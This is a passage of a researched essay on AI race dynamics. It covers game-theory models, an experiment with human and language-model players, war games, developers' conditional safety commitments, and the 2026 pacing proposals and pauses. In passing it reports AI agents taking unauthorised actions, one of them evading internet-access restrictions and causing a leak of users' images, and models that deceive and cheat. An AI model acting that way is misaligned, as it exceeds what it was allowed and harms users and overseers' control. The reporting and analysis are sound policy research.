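More competitors do not always increase the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when each team knows only its own capability, with *e* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms release AI too early, because being first is an advantage, or too late, because they may wait to learn from their rivals' first experiments.

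In an unpublished article, *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI companies are unlikely to reach an equilibrium with very little safety, since all of them would have better options. They could choose at random which company drops out, or enforce an agreement on one part of their work, such as publishing safety research.

The gains from such a deal can be large. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *m* = 0.2, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% risk of disaster. Each team has an even chance of winning the race, but the winner has only a 10% chance of avoiding disaster, so each team's expected payoff is 0.05. If the teams tossed a coin and the loser dropped out, the other could take full precautions, and each team's expected payoff before the toss would be 0.5.

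This shows that both teams have a strong reason to make a deal, but not that they will keep it. The team that lost the toss would be tempted to keep working in secret, and it would easily beat a rival that was taking every precaution. Ord's alternatives therefore need enforcement, which the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model don't have. Real companies can sign contracts and merge, so they may have more ways to avoid a race than those teams do.

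### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that safety precautions slow a developer down. But an AI system that follows instructions reliably may also sell better, and Amodei's race to the top depends on careful practices helping a company to recruit. Abraham and colleagues add that haste could cause small accidents and a public backlash, which would slow the hasty developer. If precautions sometimes help a developer to win, the pressure to drop them is weaker than the models imply.

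The models may also overstate the importance of coming first. The country that builds AGI second might learn from the first one's mistakes, or make better use of AGI throughout its economy. Abraham and colleagues note that China may already be focusing more on using AI than on having the most advanced models. In their model, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game as the advantage of coming first shrinks.

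Some omissions make the models too optimistic. Abraham and colleagues assume both countries agree on the size of the danger. Suppose in their example the United States puts the shared cost at 10 and China puts it at 40. The United States will accelerate regardless of what China does, and China, knowing this, will accelerate too. China would have kept to the baseline if it had trusted the United States to do the same, but no US promise would be credible while the United States saw the danger as small. For both to hold back, both countries have to believe the danger is large, and each has to know that the other believes it.

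The models treat a company or a country as a single person with one set of aims. They leave out researchers who might resign, voters who might object and officials who might refuse an order. They also leave out the billions of people who aren't racing but would suffer in a catastrophe too, so an outcome that is best for both players can still be reckless from everyone else's point of view.

Nobody has measured the enmity between AI developers, the value of *m*, or how far developers discount one another's precautions. Small changes in these numbers can move the calculated risk from zero to more than 50%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) takes a step towards realistic figures by separately estimating the effects of impatience, the danger developers impose on others, and the contest itself during a period of rapid AI progress.

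An equilibrium describes what players do if they calculate correctly and expect the others to do so too. But people in laboratory games often cooperate when the theory predicts betrayal, and sometimes fail to cooperate when it is in their interest.

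## How people and AI models behave in race experiments

Until recently, there was little evidence of how real people behave in the kind of race that game theorists model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reported the results of an experiment in which pairs of strangers competed online for money in such a race.

### People racing in pairs

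Each player ran a company competing for "technological supremacy". The instructions described a technology without identifying it as AI. In each round, the two players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Players also earned a small sum each round, in units worth two pence each. The table shows player 1's payment first.

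| | Player 2 plays Safe | Player 2 plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays Safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Player 1 plays Unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 units, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of their moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe in six rounds out of ten had a 36% chance of losing everything. Losers faced no setback and kept their round payments. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

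The next table shows what a player could expect on average from playing the same move throughout.

| | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player always Unsafe, rival always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Player always Safe, rival always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both always play Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

With a 10% maximum, two players do slightly better if both always play Unsafe. With the higher maximums, the table shows a stag hunt, because each player does best by matching the other. But players could also mix their moves, which makes cooperation harder, because someone who plays Unsafe once and then always plays Safe beats an always-Safe rival by half a step, at little risk.

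Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected players to be more careful with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, but from the second round on, both groups played Unsafe 56% of the time. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice of coin-flip gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it didn't. They later added the group with the 10% maximum, which played Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the others.

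The main findings come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Fernández Domingos and Han ran them after these results, so the findings are more likely than confirmed predictions to be flukes. The strongest pattern was that players were more likely to switch to Unsafe after their opponent played it. If a player's own last move was Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were 83% higher when the opponent had just played Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002; *e*^0.607 = 1.83). A player with a 50% chance of playing Unsafe after the opponent played Safe would have a 65% chance after the opponent played Unsafe.

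When both players had just played Safe, players who were ahead were less likely to play Unsafe. Each step of the lead lowered the odds of playing Unsafe by 26% (coefficient −0.296, *p* = 0.048), which would turn a 50% chance into 43%. This is weak support for the paper's title. The *p*-value rises to 0.113 if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. When the player had just played Unsafe and the opponent Safe, leaders were slightly more likely to play Unsafe. A simpler analysis that combined all these situations found no significant effect of position.

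The response to the opponent is more robust, because it appears in every version of the main analysis. But in another analysis, which allows for some pairs playing Unsafe more often than others, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (*p* = 0.057), or 33% higher odds. The data also don't show why players responded this way. They might have been retaliating, copying, or expecting another Unsafe move. Fernández Domingos and Han asked players afterwards what they had expected of their competitor, but do not report the answers.

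In this experiment, one player's setback did not harm the other, so players had reason to fear that a rival would move faster, but not that it would be careless. They could also see each other's past moves, progress and accumulated risk, whereas a real developer often can't tell which precautions a rival has skipped. The game leaves out the possibility that customers will discover that a developer ignored safety and reject its product. An earlier model from the same family, described in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), includes this possibility.

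The players were not executives either. They were 28 years old on average, 44% were South African, and they could earn at most £5 on top of a £2 fee. The experiment is better evidence that people respond to a rival's conduct than of how strongly the head of an AI company would respond.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, a team that included both researchers had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared the models' first five rounds with people's.

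| Player | Share of Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

People also varied much more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. People's games covered all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two, both starting with two Safe moves. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because the human results came from 340 different players, while a single model produced all 60 of its results.

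The models also differed in what they reacted to. The opponent's last move best predicted the choices of both people and Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap between the players. Claude Opus 5 responded to the maximum risk, playing Unsafe almost always when it was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han's theoretical model predicts this behaviour at those two levels, whereas people's behaviour changed only a little.

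Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer that let AI agents make such choices could therefore make them compete carefully or recklessly by changing a sentence in the prompt.

Pham and colleagues tried races of three, four and five players with only two of the models. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 16% of its moves with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. The rates for GPT-5.4-nano were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players, although Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that danger will do so when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. But this was a weak test, because there were ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and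 adding players also changed the payoffs and the prompt.

In these larger races, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. With a risk-taking executive, it played Unsafe more often when leading than when last. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because a player who often plays Unsafe tends to end up in the lead. The same problem affects the human results, since Unsafe moves also put people ahead.

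It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Its choices also changed when different letters stood for Safe and Unsafe. The seven models in the comparison may also have reacted to the word "safe" as much as to the payoffs. Developers have since released stronger models.

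### War games with experts

War games are less controlled than experiments but more realistic, because players can threaten, spy, negotiate and lie, and many of them know the subject. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between 2020 and 2024. Four teams, usually of two or three people, play the American and Chinese governments and technology companies. They choose their actions at the same time and can keep some secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes, partly by rolling dice.

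The players included staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks, as well as many students. At least 39 sessions had someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to. Several things kept happening:

- When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They told governments how important safety was and then neglected it themselves until the end.
- Spying was common, and teams often condemned in public what they were doing in private.
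- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly. When one did, at least one well-resourced team usually broke it in secret.
- No team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered the choice in almost every game.

The players who represented China's government took safety at least as seriously as those who represented America's, and the company teams were less responsible than either. Since most sessions took place in Britain and the United States, this is evidence of how Western players imagine China, not of what its government would do. It does suggest that the players could race against China without thinking it was reckless.

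The rules probably produced some of these patterns. The game gives each team its own victory conditions, and its designers made companies outpace governments that don't act early. The facilitator privately asks each party to an agreement whether it wants to cheat, which may prompt players to consider it. Players face no consequences after the session, so they have less reason than real leaders to hold back at the end. The three facilitators also helped design the game and drew the lessons themselves, and they had written records of only 17 sessions.

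RAND runs exercises called "Day After AGI", in which players advise the US president during a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Players first learn from intelligence reports that China's leaders have approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has built what it considers AGI and asks for the government's support. Players in the series are often senior. The 119 participants in a later scenario, about an AI-generated virus, were government officials, analysts and subject experts (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*).

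Players who received the same reports about China recommended opposite policies. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response.

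In the formal models, these same beliefs determine whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. But RAND's players already held their beliefs when they arrived, so the exercises can't show that changing someone's mind about the danger would change their advice. China also appeared only in reports and could not react to what the Americans did. Girven, who writes about the exercises for RAND, says their goal is "not prediction but preparedness". The exercises are useful for finding out what officials would want to know, such as whether a claim to have built AGI is true, but not for estimating how likely a race is.

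### A direct test of distrust

None of these studies isolates the effect of believing that a rival is careless. Fernández Domingos and Han's game could not do so even if the risk were shared, because only Unsafe moves create a lead. The winner is always the player who made more of them, so nobody can protect the world by beating a careless rival. A test of the "someone else will" argument needs some players' Unsafe moves to be more dangerous than others'.

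Researchers could randomly assign each player a maximum risk of 20%, 50% or 80%. Players would know their own maximum and their rival's progress, but not their rival's maximum. Both players would receive the same prize if the winner's technology worked, and both would lose everything if it failed. Safe and Unsafe moves would earn the same amount in each round. The only good reason to hurry would then be to stop a more dangerous rival from winning.

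Suppose the rival plays Unsafe in five rounds out of ten. A player whose maximum risk is 50% could overtake it with six Unsafe moves, at a 30% risk of disaster. If the player thinks the rival's maximum is 80%, letting the rival win seems to carry a 40% risk, so overtaking looks safer. If the player thinks the rival's maximum is 20%, letting the rival win seems to carry only a 10% risk, and the player should stay behind.

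The researchers could vary these beliefs without lying to anyone by giving each player a report on the rival's maximum and explaining that it is usually right but sometimes wrong at random. They could then compare players who faced equally dangerous rivals but received different reports. They could also pay players for accurate guesses about their rival, to learn how far players believed the reports and whether they thought worse of rivals than the evidence justified.

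Some groups could play for a prize that only the winner receives, which would show how much the wish to win adds to distrust. Others could learn the rival's true maximum halfway through, as they might from an inspection. The most revealing pairs would be those in which each player had a maximum of 20% but had been falsely told that the other's was 80%. If they raced until they learned the truth and then slowed down, mistaken distrust would have caused the race.

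## Promises to slow down if others do

A developer is more likely to hold back if it expects its rivals to hold back too. It can try to create that expectation with a conditional commitment, a promise to slow down or stop that takes effect only if others do the same. In 2026, the heads of several leading companies talked about slowing down together, but by early December they had not agreed on how or when.

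### Why nobody moves first

Suppose two flatmates each promise to give up smoking if the other does. If both keep smoking, neither has broken the promise, since the other hasn't stopped. They would also keep their promises if they both stopped. The promises only rule out one flatmate stopping while the other carries on, so they don't help the flatmates to start quitting.

In a larger group, the result depends on how many others each member waits for. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small change in one member's number can greatly change the result. Suppose five developers will slow down once 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others have done so, respectively. The first slows down, the second follows, and soon all five have slowed down. But if the first decides to wait for one other, none of them slows down, even though the other four have the same conditions as before.

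An agreement could still get these five to slow down, because each is willing to if the other four do. They could sign a document that takes effect once all five have signed. The table lists this and three other ways to break the deadlock.

| Method | Why it helps | What the others must be able to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Shared start date | Everybody stops on the same day, so nobody goes first | Whether each developer really stopped |
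| Public trigger | Everybody stops when a specified event occurs, such as a model reaching a certain score | The event, measured in the same way at every company |
| Threshold number of signers | The promise binds nobody until enough others have signed | Who has signed, and whether they comply |
| Trial stop | One developer stops for a limited time and resumes if nobody follows | That it has stopped, and that the stop wasn't already in its plans |

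An agreement that takes effect only when enough parties sign can work even in a prisoner's dilemma, if somebody enforces it. The two fishing crews earn 2 each when both overfish and 3 each when both limit their catch. If the agreement requires both signatures, a crew that signs loses nothing if the other refuses and gains 1 if the other signs. Without enforcement, each crew would sign and then overfish, hoping to earn 4 while the other limits its catch.

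The threshold is hard to choose. If an agreement among five developers takes effect with four signatures, each would like to be the one left free to race, but if it needs all five, any one of them can block it. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named countries and is still not in force because some of them refuse. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had a lower threshold and took effect in 2005 without the United States.

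If developers know a slowdown's start date in advance, they may rush to finish a training run before it arrives. The Rundown AI adds that a workable slowdown would need conditions for restarting, a list of the activities it covers, rules about evidence and somebody with the authority to decide.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, favours a trial stop by the United States. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race. A country or company that makes a trial stop risks losing only the ground its rivals can gain during the pause.

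### A trigger that everyone can measure

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a public trigger based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. More capable models generally have lower perplexity. In a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If he means the natural logarithm, that is a perplexity of about 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely options for each next piece of text.

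Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until people can understand and monitor AI better. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring tools, which read the reasoning a model writes as it works.

Companies can't compare their perplexity scores directly, however, because their models divide text into pieces, called tokens, differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms for all the tokens add up to 140 for each. A model that divides the passage into 200 tokens averages 0.70 per token, while one that divides it into 280 averages 0.50. The second model would seem to have gone far past the limit, although it predicts the passage no better.

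In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an outside body could fairly easily solve this with a shared set of test data. They worry more about cheating. For example, a developer could train a model never to write the letter Z, which would make its perplexity infinite on any text containing a Z but leave it almost as capable as before. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have to read a company's training code and data to catch subtler ones.

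Under a limit on perplexity, developers could also discover better training methods without using them. Capabilities could then jump if one developer broke the agreement or a thief stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues still think companies should adopt the limit, because they could improve the standard later and the delay would be useful in the meantime.

### What the companies have put in writing

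In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This promise doesn't require anyone else to slow down, so it avoids the flatmates' problem. But OpenAI itself judges whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival is to AGI. Its founders distrusted Google DeepMind and then one another, which suggests that few rivals would qualify. The clause also doesn't apply if OpenAI is just as close to AGI as the rival.

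OpenAI may no longer intend to honour the clause. Euronews (2026) noticed that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside for anyone, although the Charter was still on the company's website in June. In the new principles, OpenAI promises to explain when, how and why they change. In June, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow the most advanced development when necessary, and in the same document listed building an automated AI researcher among its three main goals.

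Companies have also written down what they may do if a rival is careless. Under the version of its Preparedness Framework published in April 2025, OpenAI may relax the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's.

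That last condition should prevent two companies with the same clause from taking turns weakening their safeguards until none are left. If one company lowers its safeguards to just above a rival's, the rival can't use the clause to go lower, because it is already the less careful of the two. But the least careful developer then sets the minimum for everyone else.

A clause that lets a company relax its safety rules if any rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards takes effect more easily than a promise to slow down if all rivals do. Suppose a company has four rivals that act independently. If each has a 10% chance of releasing such a model in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). If each has a 50% chance of agreeing to slow down, the chance that all four agree is only 6% (0.5⁴).

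Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is more openly conditional. In the February 2025 version, the company says that some precautions do society much less good unless every relevant developer takes them. It recommends these precautions to the whole industry and says that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. If every developer took this position, they could all endorse a precaution without any of them having to take it.

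Anthropic's promise was firmer in the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, where it promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic added that it might lower its requirements if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk.

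Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was stepping away from its commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors were moving ahead quickly. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said that its tests often did not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had done little.

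Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would still delay development if it believed it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The condition is sensible because a leader has time to wait. But when several companies are within a few months of each other, each can plausibly say that it isn't clearly ahead.

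Chris Painter of the evaluator METR took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also feared that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

Anthropic had weakened its promise because it thought pausing alone would do no good. Six months later, however, it paused some training alone, and in November it announced a delay to its next model. Here its written policy was a poor guide to its actions, because it did more than the policy required.

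### From the employees' statement to the September essay

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which eventually had 1,171 signatures. The signatories write that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They note that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

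The signatories are asking for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown, and none of them promises to do anything. Someone who thinks the present pace is fine could sign because it might not be fine next year. This probably helped to attract senior people, including Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon.

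John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic would each slow down if the other did, but neither knows this about the other, so both keep racing. Even if each privately learns that the other is willing, OpenAI may still fear that Anthropic doesn't know OpenAI is willing and will keep racing as a precaution, and vice versa. A public list of names removes some of that doubt.

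OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training within weeks of the statement. Heath reported on August 18 in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. Anthropic followed with a partial pause. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old job.

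Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw these pauses as a direct result of the employees' statement. The companies gave other reasons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic cited its own models' unauthorised actions. Roon, a popular AI commentator widely thought to work at OpenAI, welcomed the pauses but wrote that next time companies should act "before there's any absurd loss of control events".

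After something had gone wrong, both companies were therefore willing to pause part of their work without a promise from anyone else, but not for long. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

Chief executives had already begun to say they might pause or slow down together. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if every company and country joined it. In September, according to Axios, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he called on companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules. A few days later, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to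 slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), Slashdot's summary of a Bloomberg report.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, the day after that report. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Studying the alignment of the models of that time would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. Amodei argues that if pacing gained an extra year or two before models became critically capable, researchers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

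By pacing he does not mean halting training. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without help from governments.
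3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has since begun working with such evaluators. The other two steps require someone else to agree. Amodei's only unconditional promise is therefore to let outsiders watch, which would not slow Anthropic much but would help rivals believe any later promise to slow down.

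Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" on X. Gibson also counts Altman's comments to his staff as support, though Bloomberg had reported them the day before the essay appeared. Neither man promised anything specific. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* later described Altman presenting three proposals the industry had discussed to employees, and predicted that OpenAI would struggle to get every leading developer to agree on one.

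The executives also set different conditions, though they seem to agree, partly because nobody has asked them to sign the same document. Altman referred to other leading developers, and Hassabis to every company and country. Amodei wants companies in democracies to coordinate, and he doesn't require the steps to happen in order. If all the American companies slowed down and the Chinese ones didn't, Altman's condition might be met, but Hassabis's would not.

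### The November measures and what they delay

On November 30, Amodei announced two further steps that Anthropic would take alone. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that he could extend it if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

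Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the delay as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei would like all companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

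He called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project instead estimated how much the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities, using a computer model of AI research in which AI speeds up the work of building better AI. Lifland reports that the model gives a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

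The figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can still run experiments, improve existing models and find better training methods, some of which they can use when pretraining starts in January. The main loss is that the new model begins to help with research six weeks later. If it would have made research 7% faster, for example, the company loses 42 × 0.07, or about 3 days, of progress. (This is a simple illustration, not the project's own calculation.)

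Waiting periods have a larger effect when a company applies them to every new model, because each delay slows the work on the next one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives its own estimates, made with the AI Futures Project's model. The table shows both sets of results.

| Measure | Estimate by | What it delays | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay, once | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
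| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
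| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

Even the 60-day wait would gain about four months, far less than the year or two Amodei hoped for in September. Gould and Bostock explain that during each wait, researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

These estimates are very uncertain, and their agreement is weak confirmation because both come from the same model. Lifland and his colleagues also want a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. But the basic reason for the result is easy to check. If a company delays one stage of its work and continues the rest, its overall progress is delayed by much less than that stage is.

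The estimate also leaves out Amodei's stated purpose for the delay, which was security work. If six weeks of that work stopped a thief from stealing the model, that could matter more than a few days' difference in when it arrived. The estimate is therefore evidence only against delaying to gain time.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the delay was real. The commenter suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and moved its computers to the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably reveal it.

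Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal hours after Amodei's essay. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, describes it as a moving cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would raise the cap as they grew more confident about safety. Altman and Brockman also want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model crosses a new capability threshold. They argue that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind, but they don't explain how anyone would enforce the cap.

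They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. According to 凤凰网, the pause followed several incidents. In one, an agent got around restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images.

### Who should set the pace

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop without waiting for anyone. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He calculates that if six more generations of models remained before people lost control, waiting 14 days for each would gain at most 84 days. He objects that Amodei recommends longer waits but won't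 adopt them unless competitors do. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world must take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

That principle is persuasive if stopping alone would delay the catastrophe. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic by supposing an 80% chance that things go well if it leads and 60% if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then look like a mistake. But the calculation leaves out whether Anthropic makes its rivals hurry, and whether stopping would persuade any of them to slow down.

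In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Dave Karpf objects to letting the companies choose their own speed at all. He grants that Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and that Amodei's worries did not stop him from taking the company public. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He doubts that outside evaluators can restrain a company unless the government requires them, as it does in banking.

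Anthropic's record supports Karpf's point about companies revising their promises. It dropped its promise to pause when it decided that pausing alone made no sense, and nobody outside the company could stop it. But Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei asks governments to require embedded evaluators at every leading company and says that some kinds of coordination need government support. Karpf's objection applies better to the plan's voluntary measures than to the whole plan.

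The case for those measures is that acting first lets a developer show it would keep an agreement. How much this helps depends on how much the developer gives up. Suppose a rival is 50% confident that Anthropic would honour a joint slowdown. If a sincere company has a 60% chance of making some large sacrifice first and an insincere one has a 30% chance, seeing it raises the rival's confidence to 67%. If the sacrifice is so small that an insincere company has a 50% chance of making it, confidence rises only to 55%. In the earlier example of two countries in a stag hunt, each needed 60% confidence to hold back, so only the larger sacrifice would be enough.

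Giving outsiders access to a company's records is probably stronger evidence of sincerity than a short delay, because an insincere company would have more to hide. A pause that costs the company revenue is also stronger evidence than one that fits its existing schedule. By these standards, the embedded evaluators may build more trust than the 14-day wait, if they are free to report what they find.

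Governments have used one-sided promises before. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't, and would not be the first to resume. The United States gave up little by promising this, since it had finished a large series of tests the year before, and negotiations over a test ban had been going on for years. Even so, the promise showed he was serious, and eight weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests.

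An informal moratorium had failed two years earlier, when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961. The Americans knew almost at once, because explosions in the atmosphere can be detected from far away. Rivals would find it much harder to tell whether Anthropic had started pretraining before January.

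## Agreements and laws that bind every developer

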